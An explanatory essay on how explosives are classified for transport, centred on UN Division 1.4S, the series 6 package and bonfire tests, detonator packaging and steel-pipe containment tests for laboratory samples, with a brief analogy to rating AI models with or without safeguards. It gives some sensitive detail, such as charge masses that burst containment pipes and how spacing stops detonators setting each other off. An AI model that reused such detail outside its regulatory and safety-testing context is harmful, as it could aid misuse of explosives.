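# Explosives classified as packaged: Division 1.4S and the rating of AI models with or without their safeguards

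## How explosives are classified for transport and what 1.4S means

Should a hazard rating describe a dangerous thing by itself, or together with the protection around it?

Transport law classifies explosives as packaged, so the same article can have one hazard code in one kind of packaging and a different code in another. AI developers and regulators can similarly assess a model with or without its safeguards, but their practice is much less settled than transport law.

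Explosives are Class 1 of the nine classes in the international system for dangerous goods. The United Nations' *Recommendations on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2019) contain Model Regulations, which a committee of experts drafts. Governments and transport organisations base their own binding rules on these regulations. The United Nations' *Manual of Tests and Criteria* (2019) describes the tests used to classify explosives. In each country, a national body called the competent authority makes, approves or accepts the classification.

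Class 1 has six divisions, according to the kind of hazard:

- Division 1.1 covers explosives with a mass explosion hazard, meaning that almost the entire load can go off virtually at once.
- Division 1.2 covers those that throw dangerous fragments but do not mass-explode.
- Division 1.3 covers those whose main hazard is fire, with at most a minor blast or minor projections.
- Division 1.4 covers those with no significant hazard. Any effects stay largely within the package.
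- Division 1.5 covers substances that could mass-explode but are very hard to set off.
- Division 1.6 covers extremely insensitive articles with no mass explosion hazard.

The mildest ratings are in Division 1.4, so the numbers are not strictly in order of danger. A whole shipload of a Division 1.5 substance could still explode at once, and the substance is in 1.5 only because such an explosion is very unlikely.

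The letter after the division number stands for one of thirteen compatibility groups, which determine which explosives may be transported together. The numbers and letters combine into 35 possible codes. Most letters depend on what the product contains. For example, A is for a primary explosive, which detonates easily even in tiny amounts, G is for fireworks and other pyrotechnics, and J is for an article that also contains a flammable liquid. A competent authority can usually assign these letters from a description. Group S is defined by the product's effects, so only test results can show whether a product belongs in it. An article that fits the description of another group can still qualify for group S, which gives it the code 1.4S, the least restrictive in the class.

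### The two stages

In the first stage of classification, testers determine whether a product belongs in Class 1 and whether it is safe enough to transport. In the second stage, they determine which division it belongs in.

Test series 1 to 4 make up the first stage. Series 1 and 2 are for substances not designed as explosives, such as an industrial chemical with a suspicious molecular structure. Testers expose a sample to shock, then heat and ignite other samples inside a closed vessel. Series 1 shows whether the substance has explosive properties. Series 2 uses much the same apparatus, with less stringent criteria, to show whether the substance is too insensitive for the explosives class. For a substance designed as an explosive, testers start with series 3, in which they drop a weight on it, rub it, keep it hot and ignite it. In series 4, articles and packaged goods have to survive heat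 and a fall.

Packaging matters even at this stage. A substance that fails the impact, friction or burning test cannot be transported in that form, but its maker can encapsulate or package it and submit the packaged product to the drop test. The maker of an article that fails series 4 can resubmit it in different packaging.

The United Nations Manual follows the explosive hexanitrostilbene through the whole procedure. In the first stage, 100 g of the powder sat at 75 °C for 48 hours without igniting, heating itself or visibly decomposing. It also passed the impact and friction tests, and when lit it burned without exploding. These results made it acceptable for transport as an explosive but did not determine its division. For the second stage, the testers put a detonator into a fibreboard drum holding 50 kg. The drum detonated and left a crater, as did three drums tested together. This put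 hexanitrostilbene in Division 1.1, so the testers did not need to burn any drums.

### Three tests on packages as shipped

The drum trials belong to test series 6, which separates Divisions 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. Testers apply it to packages in the condition and packaging in which a carrier would receive them. Of the arrangements that are realistic for the packing method and the journey, they must use the one that produces the most severe result. The figures below come from the 2019 Manual. An eighth edition has since appeared, and the catalogue of the United Nations' *Recommendations on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* does not list series 6 among the main changes in its latest amendment, adopted in December 2024.

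In **test 6(a), the single package test**, testers place one package on a steel plate 3 mm thick and surround it with earth or sand, at least half a metre deep in every direction, or a full metre for a package larger than 0.15 m³. They then set off one article near the middle, using its own igniter or detonator if it has one. For a packaged substance, they use a standard detonator if the substance is meant to detonate and a small igniter if it is meant to burn. A crater, a damaged plate, a measurable blast or scattered earth counts as evidence of a mass explosion and points to Division 1.1. The testers run three trials unless an earlier one is decisive.

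**Test 6(b), the stack test,** uses a similar set-up to 6(a), but with enough packages to make up 0.15 m³ (a cube a little over half a metre on each side), covered with a metre of earth or sand. Testers set off an article in a package near the centre. If the contents of more than one package explode practically at the same instant, the product goes into Division 1.1. The signs are the same as in the single package test, but appreciably larger than one package would produce. Testers may skip the stack test if the single package test leaves the outside of the package undamaged, or if the contents explode too weakly to set off a neighbouring package. The Manual gives sample results for 6(a) but not for 6(b). The stated reason is that 6(b) results are too specific to the packaging or article tested.

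**Test 6(c), the external fire test,** uses a bonfire and decides most of what matters for 1.4S. Testers place the packages on a metal grid, small ones in a group of at least 0.15 m³ and larger ones normally in threes. If the fuel is wood, the grid stands a metre above the ground. The fire must engulf the packages, reach 800 °C and last at least 30 minutes, or until the explosive has had time to react. Aluminium witness screens, two metres square and 2 mm thick, stand four metres from the packages on three sides. If the articles are likely to throw fragments or flame in one direction, the testers turn them so that the fragments will probably hit a screen. Cameras record the result, and observers compare it with graded limits.

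| Observation | 1.4S up to | 1.4 with another letter up to | Beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireball or jet of flame | 1 m past the flames of the fire | the witness screens | 1.3 |
| Burning material thrown from the packages | 5 m | 15 m | 1.3 |
| Damage to a witness screen | a 4 mm dent | a deeper dent, but no hole | 1.2 |
| Energy of a metal fragment | 8 joules | 20 joules | 1.2 |
| Burning time per 100 kg of explosive | no shorter than 330 seconds | no shorter than 35 seconds | 1.3 |

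A product that mass-explodes in the fire is classified as 1.1, whatever its other results. Any single result in the middle column rules out S.

The fragment limit is easier to picture as a speed. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a fragment of mass *m* with energy *E* travels at √(2*E*/*m*). For 25 g, roughly the weight of an AA battery, and 8 joules, that is √(2 × 8 / 0.025) = √640, or about 25 metres per second (some 90 km/h). At 20 joules the same fragment travels at 40 metres per second. Testers find the energy by weighing the fragment, measuring how far it landed from the packages and looking up the two values in a table, where 25 g at 46.8 m corresponds to 8 joules. For a 100 g fragment, the 8-joule distance is 16.2 m and the 20-joule distance is 35.6 m. If a 100 g fragment lands 20 m away, the product is in Division 1.4 but not in group S, and if it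 lands 40 m away, the product is in Division 1.2. The table applies only to metal fragments, and testers have to consider the hazard from other fragments separately.

The burning times look arbitrary until one converts them into heat. The United Nations Manual gives the heat flux at distance *R* from a fire as

*F* = *CE* / (4π*R*²*t*)

where *E* is the total energy of the explosive, *t* the burning time and *C* a constant of 0.33. With 100 kg of explosive at 12,500 joules per gram, a burn of 330 seconds produces about 4 kilowatts per square metre at a distance of 5 m. A burn of 35 seconds produces about the same flux at 15 m. So the two limits are one level of heat at two distances, and a firefighter can come three times as close to a load that just qualifies for 1.4S as to one that only just avoids Division 1.3.

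A product that stays within every limit in the 1.4S column generally gets the code. Certain listed articles must also pass a fourth test, 6(d), in which testers set off an article in a package with no earth around it. A product with no hazardous effects may leave Class 1. Musk xylene, a synthetic fragrance ingredient whose molecule is similar to TNT's, did so after three 50 kg drums of it only burned slowly in the fire. Under the United Nations Model Regulations, when a substance leaves Class 1 because of series 6 tests on a particular type and size of package, its new listing should restrict it to that type and size.

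These tests have limits. Testers normally perform the fire test only once, so a single bonfire can decide between 1.4S and a stricter code. The competent authority may also waive the tests for group S if it has results for a comparable article, which requires someone to judge what is comparable. The Manual warns that its procedures will not "unerringly" produce a proper classification and that they assume the testers are competent.

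### The definition of 1.4S, clause by clause

Under the United Nations Model Regulations, a product belongs in group S if its packing or design keeps any hazardous effects of accidental functioning within the package. If fire has degraded the package, some blast and projections may escape, but not enough to significantly hinder firefighting or other emergency work in the immediate vicinity.

The opening words, "so packed or designed", let an article qualify in either of two ways. One article may be so weak that it would hardly hurt anyone even outside its box. Another may be powerful enough to take off a hand, but qualify because its box contains the explosion. Both boxes are marked 1.4S, so a carrier can't tell from the code which is which. This hardly matters to the carrier as long as the boxes stay shut.

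Group S strictly requires that any hazardous effects of accidental functioning stay inside the package. Accidental functioning means that the explosive ignites or initiates unintentionally, for instance because something knocked the package or a component failed. Division 1.4 as a whole has a looser standard, which requires only that the effects be "largely" confined to the package. Sound or a wisp of smoke outside the package would not necessarily breach either standard, because the definition of group S concerns hazardous effects.

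The definition makes an exception for fire because a cardboard box that has burned away can no longer contain anything. The exception instead requires that blast and projections not significantly hinder firefighters nearby. It does not mention heat, but the fire test covers heat too, by limiting flames and burning time. The test's limits also put numbers on the phrase "immediate vicinity", and most of them concern what happens within a few metres of the packages.

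The American version is weaker as written. As of June 2026, the table of codes in section 173.52 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions, Classification and Packaging for Class 1* omits the words about confinement within the package and the condition about fire. It requires only that the effects of accidental functioning do not significantly hinder or prohibit firefighting or other emergency response nearby. The looser limit meant for fire-damaged packages therefore applies to all packages. Section 173.58 of the same rules mentions confinement but does not require it, since a product qualifies if the package confines the hazardous effects *or* if blast and projections do not significantly hinder emergency responders.

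If the two definitions are read literally, an article that bursts an intact box and throws a few weak fragments could be 1.4S in the United States but fail the international definition. The practical gap is probably smaller, because the American rules put new explosives through the same tests 6(a), 6(b) and 6(c), with 6(d) for the listed articles. Still, the international wording means that nothing dangerous comes out of an intact package, while the American wording allows something to come out if emergency crews can cope with it.

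### Why packaging changes the hazard

The same explosive can have different ratings depending on its packaging. The United Nations Model Regulations describe Class 1 as unique in that the type of packaging frequently has a decisive effect on the hazard.

Suppose a carton holds a hundred small articles, each containing one gram of explosive. The carton has to withstand a one-gram explosion if only one article goes off, but a hundred-gram explosion if they all go off together. By the usual cube-root rule for blast, the larger explosion produces the same peak pressure at about 4.6 times the distance. The carton holds the same amount of explosive in both cases, so the packaging controls how much of it reacts at once.

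Spacing is the simplest way to keep one article from setting off another. A shock wave weakens quickly as it spreads, so a gap of a few centimetres can be enough to leave a neighbouring article dented instead of detonating it. Foam, fibreboard or a divider in the gap helps further by absorbing part of the shock and slowing fragments. Orientation matters for articles that direct their energy one way, since they may set each other off when packed nose to tail but may not when packed side by side.

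A stronger container can make an explosive more dangerous. Burning explosives produce hot gas, and if the gas can escape, the pressure stays low and the material may only burn. If a tight container holds the gas in, the pressure rises, most explosives burn faster, and the burning can turn into an explosion or even a detonation. This is why several tests in the Manual involve heating or igniting a substance in a closed vessel. A propellant can be safer in a vented box that comes apart early, while a small device can be safer in a rigid box that can stop its fragments.

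Quantity matters partly because the outer layers of a large mass confine the inner ones and keep their heat in. This is why the Model Regulations include a note that a Division 1.5 substance is more likely to go from burning to detonating when a ship carries it in large quantities.

The contents also matter. In the sample results for test 6(a), a porous gun propellant exploded in a 60-litre fibreboard drum, while a non-porous propellant of the same general type did not explode in the same kind of drum. The United Nations Manual attributes most test outcomes to the intrinsic properties of the substance, but notes that packaging can also affect them. Packaging often decides an explosive's division, though in some cases no practical box would reduce the hazard enough to change it.

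The code also rates the product as packaged because the people who rely on it encounter the product in its package. A loader has to know which goods can be placed next to each other. A fire crew at a burning lorry has minutes to decide whether to fight the fire or clear the area, and the hazard of the bare article matters to that decision only if the crew will face it unpackaged. The United Nations Recommendations describe labels as recognisable from a distance and as a first guide to handling, stowage and segregation. Their stated aim is to make transport feasible as well as safe. If every box carried the code for its contents at their most dangerous, many harmless consignments would travel under severe restrictions, and fire crews would stand back from fires they could have put out.

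However, the rating depends on the package staying as it was in the test. If the packaging degrades in a way that might affect the result, someone has to verify the classification again, and the American rules forbid transporting a leaking or damaged package of explosives. People who handle the article after unpacking need other information. For chemicals, this generally comes from the GHS, the wider system that also covers supply and workplace use.

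Under the United Nations Model Regulations, an existing explosive in a new design of package must be classified again if the competent authority considers it a new product. A new type of inner packaging is enough, and the Manual adds a new arrangement of the articles. The drafters warn in a note that a relatively minor change to an inner or outer packaging can turn a lesser hazard into a mass explosion hazard. For example, if someone removes a cardboard divider to fit more articles into a carton, the articles touch, and an explosion that would have been confined to one of them can set off the rest.

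If the hazard division depends on the packaging, the classification document should include the packaging mark or describe the permitted inner, intermediate and outer packagings. Manufacturers can use the default codes for fireworks without running series 6 tests, but only for fireworks in fibreboard boxes. In *UN test results*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommends classification by testing for explosives in novel packaging or in packaging different from that of the original test, and it expects a record of the packaging arrangement before the trial begins. TT Club, a transport insurer, advises customers not to repackage Class 1 cargo without a specialist. The narrower American definition of a "new explosive" covers a change in formulation, design or process that alters the explosive's properties, but does not mention the package.

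### Terms for the AI cases

In the AI cases, a *model* is a trained AI system, such as the language model behind a chatbot. Its *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. *Deployment safeguards* are measures that reduce the risk from a model in use. Some developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, some add classifiers (separate programs that screen what users send and what the model returns), and most also monitor use and limit who gets access. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after accounting for the safeguards, and it is the nearest AI equivalent of what a 1.4S code describes.

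## Detonators and laboratory samples: packaging that changes the classification

A blasting detonator is a thin metal or plastic tube that miners and demolition crews use to set off a larger charge. It typically holds a small amount of a very sensitive explosive, such as lead azide, and a more powerful one, such as PETN (pentaerythritol tetranitrate). A detonator has to be easy to set off, so a maker who wants a milder hazard code usually has to change the packaging.

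The Dangerous Goods List in the United Nations Model Regulations gives each type of blasting detonator three entries with different codes. The test results for the packaged detonator determine which entry applies.

| Type of detonator | 1.1B | 1.4B | 1.4S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-electric | UN 0029 | UN 0267 | UN 0455 |
| Non-electric assembly (with its fuse or tube attached) | UN 0360 | UN 0361 | UN 0500 |
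| Electric | UN 0030 | UN 0255 | UN 0456 |
| Electronic programmable | UN 0511 | UN 0512 | UN 0513 |

An electric detonator fires when current flows through its two leg wires. A non-electric one fires when a flame or shock reaches it through a fuse or plastic tube. An electronic detonator contains a circuit that controls the delay and checks the firing command.

The entries for electronic detonators are the newest. According to the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA, 2025), the competent authority in the United States, a July 2022 rule added them to the American list. The packing table in the Code of Federal Regulations still lacked them in June 2026. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) added a transition period to its air transport rules for 2025 and 2026, during which shippers could still use the numbers for electric detonators when shipping electronic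 ones.

Group B covers articles that contain a primary explosive and have fewer than two effective protective features. Blasting detonators belong to group B even if they contain no primary explosive, unless they qualify for group S.

### One detonator, three codes

Suppose a detonator contains 1 g of explosive, and the maker packs 50 of them in a carton.

In the first version, the detonators lie side by side with their charges touching. When one fires, its shock and shell fragments hit the neighbouring charges almost at once, and those charges are sensitive to such impacts. All 50 go off practically together and leave a crater in the single package test, so the code is 1.1B.

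In the second version, the maker turns every other detonator round, so that the charged end of one lies beside the empty end of the next. A coil of leg wire surrounds each detonator, and cardboard dividers separate the rows. If one detonator fires, it now only dents the others, though the carton may still split and let a few fragments out. In the bonfire, the detonators go off one at a time as each gets hot enough, and one dents a witness screen by more than 4 mm without piercing it. That dent rules out group S, so the code is 1.4B.

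In the third version, the maker divides the detonators among small inner boxes and puts thicker cushioning between the boxes and the outer wall. If one detonator fires, the cushioning stops the fragments and the carton stays shut. To qualify for 1.4S, blasting detonators, like some other articles, must also pass test 6(d), the unconfined package test, and this carton would pass.

The third version still has to pass the fire test, where the cushioning may burn away before the detonators fire. A 0.1 g splinter of shell reaches the 8-joule limit for group S at 400 metres per second, and the 20-joule limit for Division 1.4 at about 630 metres per second. A more powerful detonator could therefore pass when tested in an intact carton but fail in the fire. Dividers can take a detonator out of Division 1.1, but each detonator also has to be fairly weak to reach 1.4S.

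### Inner packaging and marking in the United States

Under the general packing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, articles whose explosive has no outer casing must be kept from rubbing or knocking together, for example with padding, trays, partitions or moulded plastic. If radio or radar signals could fire an electrical article, either the packaging or the article must include shielding. The packaging materials must not react with the explosive in a way that changes its division or compatibility group.

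Small detonators can follow simpler rules. If a 1.4B or 1.4S detonator contains no more than 1 g of explosive, excluding ignition and delay charges, the packer may put up to 50 in an inner package and up to 1,000 in an outer container. A full container can therefore hold 1 kg of explosive. The outer container must meet Standard 22 of the Institute of Makers of Explosives, an American trade association. Each inner package must carry the words "1.4B Detonators" or "1.4S Detonators", so a worker who opens the container can see the code.

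A parallel exception, which does not depend on the code, covers electric detonators of the same strength with leg wires at least 4 feet (1.2 m) long, and detonators with at least 12 feet (3.7 m) of empty plastic tubing. The regulations give no reason for the lengths, but a long coil of wire or tubing probably helps to keep the detonators apart. The numerical limits are the same, but under this exception nobody may load anything on top of the container.

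### What the code changes in transport

Classification affects how much a vehicle may carry under ADR, the European agreement on the transport of dangerous goods by road. The more basic of ADR's two types of vehicle for packaged explosives may carry up to 1,000 kg of explosive in 1.1B detonators or 15,000 kg in 1.4B detonators, with no limit for 1.4S. These figures are for the explosive alone, without the metal tubes or the boxes.

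The letter affects which explosives may travel together. A detonator is dangerous next to blasting explosive because it is designed to set it off. ADR therefore allows group B detonators on the same vehicle as group D blasting explosives only if a separate compartment or a special container prevents a detonation from spreading between them. Group S goods may travel with every group except A and L.

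Under American rules, a packer may normally put group S explosives in the same box as explosives from any group except A or L, but may pack blasting detonators, even 1.4S ones, only with one another or with a short list of similar articles. If a packer combines detonators with different codes, the stricter code covers the whole box, so a single 1.1B detonator in a box of 1.4B detonators makes the box 1.1B.

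The rules for these classifications differ most in air transport. ICAO bars 1.1B detonators from all aircraft. Cargo aircraft may carry packages with up to 75 kg of 1.4B detonators or 100 kg of 1.4S, and only 1.4S may go on passenger aircraft.

### A steel pipe for laboratory samples

A chemist who has made 10 g of a new explosive cannot classify it in the same way. The fire test alone normally requires packages with a total volume of at least 0.15 m³, so the chemist would have to make far more of the substance to get permission to ship the 10 g.

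In the United States, a PHMSA special permit lets its holders depart from the normal rules under stated conditions. *DOT-SP 8451* (2019) allows them to ship up to 25 g of a solid explosive in a steel pipe without the usual classification tests, provided its energy density is no higher than that of PETN. The permit also covers substances that are otherwise forbidden in transport, if they are samples for evaluation or testing, or waste for disposal. The pipe ships as 1.4E regardless of how the sample would be classified by itself.

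The smallest version of the pipe is 14 inches (36 cm) long and has a nominal diameter of 4 inches (10 cm). It has a thick, seamless wall and a forged steel cap at each end. The caps must screw on by hand for at least five threads before the shipper tightens them with a wrench. The sample goes in a leak-proof receptacle, which the shipper centres in the pipe or wraps in cushioning to keep it away from the steel. The pipe then goes into an outer package, such as a cushioned fibreboard box. If an explosion occurs in the pipe, shippers may not reuse it under the permit.

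Three other permits for small quantities, all from PHMSA, have assigned different codes. *DOT-SP 9571* (2009) classified laboratory samples in a steel pipe as 1.4S. *DOT-SP 8228* (2022) uses 1.4E and allows up to 35 g of a substance rated 1.1C, 1.1D or 1.1G, but only 5 g of a wetted substance that is rated 1.1A or forbidden. *DOT-SP 3549* (2007) allowed up to 250 g of certain forbidden dry explosives to travel in special packaging but kept them in Division 1.1.

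### How testers chose the worst case

DOT-SP 8451 was in its forty-first revision when researchers under contract to PHMSA measured how much the 4-inch pipe could hold. In *Evaluation of Shipping Pipes used to Transport Explosives under DOT-SP-8451*, Gardner, Teter and colleagues (2020) first compared eight substances, chosen for their heats of detonation and combustion, their availability and their variety. They included military explosives, ANFO (a common mining explosive made of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil) and a pistol powder from a sporting goods shop.

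The testers put 50 g of each substance, twice the permitted mass, into a plastic bag with a detonator. In one series they centred the bag in the pipe with bubble wrap, and in another they taped it to the side wall. They left out the outer box, so only the pipe contained the explosion. They measured the pipe's circumference at the top, middle and bottom before and after each shot. The circumference started at 36.4 cm and changed only at the middle in this comparison.

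| Substance (50 g) | Middle of pipe after a centred shot | Middle of pipe after a shot at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| HMX | 38.1 cm | 39.4 cm, with a hole 8 cm long |
| Composition A-5 | 38.0 cm | 39.3 cm |
| PETN | 38.0 cm | 38.7 cm |
| CL-20 | 37.5 cm | 37.8 cm |
| Pistol powder | 36.4 cm | 37.3 cm |
| TNT, Composition B, ANFO | 36.4 cm | 36.4 cm |

The testers also put pipes with 50 g of each substance in a bonfire, without detonators. None of these pipes showed any damage, so Gardner and colleagues chose the worst case from the detonator shots alone. They picked HMX, a powerful military explosive, because it did the most damage in both positions.

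They then fired HMX charges in the centre of the pipe, increasing the mass in steps of 10 g. At 25 g, the permitted mass, the circumference grew by about 1%. At 85 g it grew by about 10%, but the pipe still held. At 95 g the explosion blew the pipe off an end cap, and a second 95 g shot did the same. The pipe therefore held 3.4 times the permitted mass, as long as the charge was in the centre.

In the last series, the testers kept the charge at 25 g and shortened the pipe an inch at a time. Every pipe from 13 inches down to 7 inches held with almost no deformation. For the first shot with the 6-inch pipe, the results table lists only a very small bulge, but the conclusions describe the shot as a failure. In a further shot, with the charge slightly nearer one end, the threads stripped, and one cap flew about 15 m with the pipe still attached.

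The 6-inch pipe likely failed because its caps were too close to the charge, so the blast hit them before it had weakened. The amount of explosive per inch does not fully explain the failure, because the 6-inch pipe had about 4.2 g of HMX per inch of length, while the 14-inch pipe had held about 6.1 g per inch.

### What the worst case does and does not cover

A container that can hold the worst content a permit allows should also hold anything milder, so nobody has to test the milder contents separately. DOT-SP 8451 applies this reasoning to alternative end caps, which a shipper may use if tests show that they contain the effect of 25 g of PETN.

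The reasoning depends on a reliable way to rank the contents. The permit ranks substances by energy density, with PETN as the upper limit, while Gardner and colleagues ranked them by damage to the pipe. The two rankings differ. CL-20 has a higher energy density than PETN but stretched the pipe less, and HMX did more damage than PETN, especially at the wall. Composition B left no mark even though 60% of it is RDX, a powerful explosive, so some of the loose material may not have reacted. Each figure also comes from a single shot. HMX was therefore the worst of the eight substances in the form tested, but another substance, or a denser pellet of one of the eight, could do more damage.

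In *DOT-SP 8451 Interpretation Request*, Mills (2025) asked PHMSA on behalf of the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman whether a shipper could send a smaller amount of a more energetic substance. By his figures, 25 g of CL-20 produces 108% of the pressure of 25 g of PETN in the pipe, so 23.1 g would match the PETN. PHMSA had accepted this kind of trade-off in 2023 for small initiators containing a CL-20 mixture, because the permit limits the total energy of articles in the pipe. The physical case for allowing a smaller amount of a loose substance also looks strong, but the permit limits the energy density of loose substances instead, and a PHMSA specialist thought it "highly likely" that this wording ruled out CL-20 in any amount.

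The position of the sample matters at least as much as its mass. The pipe contained the detonation of 85 g of HMX at its centre, but 50 g at the wall tore it open. The testers did not detonate smaller amounts of HMX at the wall, so the safety margin for a badly centred 25 g sample is unknown. The protection therefore depends on the bubble wrap that keeps the sample centred as much as on the steel.

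Articles can pierce the pipe in another way, by concentrating their energy. Gardner and colleagues also tested grenades, projectiles, boosters and shaped charges. A shaped charge, which focuses an explosion into a narrow jet, pierced the pipe from the centre with 25 g of explosive, although the same pipe had withstood more than three times as much HMX. The testers found no clear relationship between an article's explosive mass and its ability to pierce the pipe. They tried linings of steel and rubber and a filling of perlite, a light volcanic mineral. These generally reduced the damage but did not reliably prevent holes, so the testers advised against adding them to the permit.

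For articles, DOT-SP 8451 restricts the type as well as the mass. It lists the types that may travel in the pipe, such as primers, igniters and pyrotechnic valves, with a separate mass limit for each. It allows some other fuzes by road and rail, but excludes any that focus their energy at a point or along a line.

The detonator tests therefore support a narrower claim than the pipe tests. A series 6 result for detonators in a carton applies only to that detonator in that arrangement. The pipe result can cover thousands of substances, including some first made after the tests. But it depends on assumptions about which contents are worst, and on every shipper weighing the sample, centring it and tightening the caps. A detonator factory can check that each carton matches the one tested, which is harder for a laboratory because it packs a different sample each time.

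## Shaped charges and the test that 1.4S lacked

Test 6(d), which blasting detonators must pass to travel as 1.4S, entered the United Nations Manual only in 2009. Before then, an explosive could receive a code meaning that its package would confine an explosion, even though nobody had set one off in the package to check. Shaped charges for oil wells provided the clearest evidence of the problem.

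An oil well shaped charge is a small metal case that typically holds 10 to 40 g of explosive. The explosive has a cone-shaped hollow at one end, lined with thin metal. When the explosive detonates, it crushes the liner into a narrow jet of metal. Well crews use the jet to punch a hole through the well's steel lining and into the rock behind it.

### What the fire test missed

Canada's expert on the sub-committee that drafts the international transport rules described the gap in the United Nations paper *Additional test for determining 1.4S classification* (2006). At the time, a 1.4S code depended only on test 6(c), the bonfire. Testers set off an article inside its package in tests 6(a) and 6(b), but only to check for a mass explosion. In the bonfire, the package burns before the contents react. So no test covered the first half of the 1.4S definition, which requires an intact package to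 confine the hazardous effects of accidental functioning.

This hardly matters for an article that is weak however it is set off. But a small amount of detonating explosive may burn quietly in a fire and still detonate if something initiates it. *Default Classification of Conical Shaped Charges* (Weiss, Friedman and Erwin, 2019), a study for PHMSA, explains why. The explosives in oil well charges can detonate in a bonfire, but they usually only burn because the pressure inside the case stays too low. In one test report that the study reviewed, a small aluminium cap on a shaped charge failed to come off in the fire, and the charge came close to a full detonation, which put it in Division 1.1. When the maker replaced the cap with foil tape, the same charge was classified as 1.4D. A mild result in the fire can therefore mean that the charge vents well, which reveals little about what it does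 when fired as designed.

Canada had two kinds of evidence that this could happen outside a fire. The first was that, in at least one incident, a shaped charge went off when it fell onto a floor. The Canadian paper says packaging might have cushioned the fall, so the incident shows that an impact can set off a charge but not that a packaged charge would have gone off.

The second kind of evidence is stronger. The Canadians tested several shaped charges that already had a 1.4S code by firing one charge inside each package. Often the package burst violently and the explosion made holes in the witness screens. A photograph in the paper shows a hole in a steel plate. Canada then reclassified its 1.4S shaped charges, with few exceptions, as 1.4D. The paper does not give the number of firings, the weights of the charges or the share that failed. The tests show that products with a 1.4S code could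 fail the definition, but they are a poor guide to how many did so outside Canada.

The new code, 1.4D, was also something of a compromise. Canada chose it because the results did not fit the other possible codes, but recognised that some designs might belong in Division 1.2, which covers dangerous fragments. Division 1.4 requires effects "largely confined to the package", and a box that bursts violently does not seem to meet that requirement. Canada called the word "largely" subjective and left it for a later paper. The proposal covered only group S, whose definition is strict enough to test against.

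### Two decades of proposals

Governments had long known that 1.4S needed a better test. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Experts on its Twenty-Seventh Session* (1987) lists an agenda item on a better method for classifying 1.4S goods and distinguishing them from 1.4C, a code for propellants and articles that contain them. Participants thought film of packages bursting and scattering would help them decide on criteria. The American expert described laboratory experiments, mainly on small-arms ammunition, that related a projectile's energy to its penetration depth. British laboratories were running similar trials. France, the United States and Britain all expected to write proposals.

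In April 1999, Canada and Germany proposed widening the scope of test 6(a) in a two-page United Nations paper, *Explosives, 1.4 classification* (1999). The proposal evidently did not solve the problem, since Canada was still describing it seven years later.

Canada tried again in 2005, and the United States submitted an informal paper on the same item. The main objection, recorded in the United Nations' *Report of the Sub-Committee of Experts on its Twenty-Seventh Session* (2005), came from some delegations that considered the existing tests and criteria appropriate for transporting most 1.4S goods. However, there were concerns about articles, such as shaped charges and detonators, that could fall into Division 1.1, 1.2 or 1.4. Some delegations also pointed out that the sub-committee's work for the GHS required it to consider storage and use as well as transport. Most delegations wanted a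 technical discussion first, so the sub-committee sent the proposal to its working group on explosives.

The objection had some merit, since a new test costs money and most 1.4S goods would probably have passed it. In 2006 Canada accommodated it by proposing an optional test for cases where an article might do more harm when it functions than in a bonfire, or where the code depends on the packaging. Small-arms cartridges, which Canada regarded as inherently 1.4S, would not need the test.

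A harder problem was that the test might overturn existing classifications. Canada replied that an article that failed had never met the definition, so its code was already wrong. In Canada's view, the right response was to improve the packaging or change the code, not to relax the criteria to keep the article in group S. Canada added that competent authorities had always been free to run such a test, and that writing it into the Manual would make their decisions more uniform.

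Canada's reply is hard to fault as a reading of the definition, but it doesn't settle whether the wrong codes had caused much harm. Weiss and colleagues later looked for incidents in which shaped charges had reacted during transport or storage and could not identify any. That supports the delegations that saw little urgency, although a short record without accidents is weak evidence about a rare event. Firefighters and loaders who rely on the code also have no way to check it.

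### How test 6(d) works

After reviewing the 2006 proposal, the working group asked Canada for text that could go into the Manual. Canada supplied it in the United Nations' *Additional test for 1.4S classification* (2007), which sets out the following procedure:

1. The testers take one package in the condition and form in which a shipper would offer it for transport.
2. They put it on a sheet of mild steel 3 mm thick, which lies on the ground. They leave out the earth or sand that surrounds the package in test 6(a), so the box has to hold without any support.
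3. They choose how to set off the contents. An article with its own detonator or igniter fires by that means, or by a substitute with the same effect if that is impracticable. If an article has no such device, the testers make one near the centre of the package function as designed, or replace it with another article that has the same effect.
4. They fire it and watch for heat, flame, fragments, explosion and damage to the package. They may record the test on video, and they wait for a safe period before approaching.
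5. They do this three times, unless an earlier result is decisive. If the results are ambiguous, they run more trials.

The draft also covered packaged substances, which testers would set off in the same way as in test 6(a).

This test differs from the bonfire in the choice made in step 3. A detonator at the right point will make a shaped charge form a jet, which heat may never do. The test therefore assumes that the accident produces the article's full designed effect, regardless of how likely such an accident is.

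### Where to draw the line

The procedure in the fifth edition of the Manual (2009) is much the same as in the draft, but the criteria differ. In both versions, any one of these effects outside the package rules out group S.

| Effect | 2007 draft | 2009 Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Steel plate under the package | any damage | a dent or a hole |
| Flame | a fireball or jet reaching more than 1 m | a flash or flame that could ignite nearby material, such as a sheet of paper 25 cm away |
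| Package | the package and its contents break up and scatter | the package breaks up and throws out explosive contents |
| Fragments | a metal fragment with more than 8 joules | any projection that passes right through the packaging |

The draft took its limits for flames and fragments from the fire test. Those limits suit a firefighter who keeps some distance from burning packages, but a loader may be holding the box when something inside it goes off. A 25 g fragment that leaves the box at 20 metres per second has an energy of ½ × 0.025 × 20² = 5 joules. It would have passed under the draft, but it fails under the adopted rule because it left the box. The adopted rule accepts a fragment that sticks in the wall of the box, however much energy it had.

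The 2009 criteria are closer to Canada's original idea than Canada's later draft was. In 2006, Canada proposed that nothing should pierce the package, no flame should come through it and the box should remain intact. The draft relaxed all three conditions and was slightly inconsistent about flames, because it gave "visible flames outside the package" as an example of a decisive result while its criteria allowed flames of up to a metre. The adopted text restored the strict rule for fragments and tightened the one for flames, but it lets a box split if the explosives stay inside.

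The two versions also differ on which products need the test. Under the draft, someone would have had to judge whether a product would do more harm when it functioned than it had in the fire. The 2009 edition instead requires the test for a fixed list of articles and no longer requires it for packaged substances. A list is easier to apply consistently, but it will not cover a new kind of article until somebody adds it.

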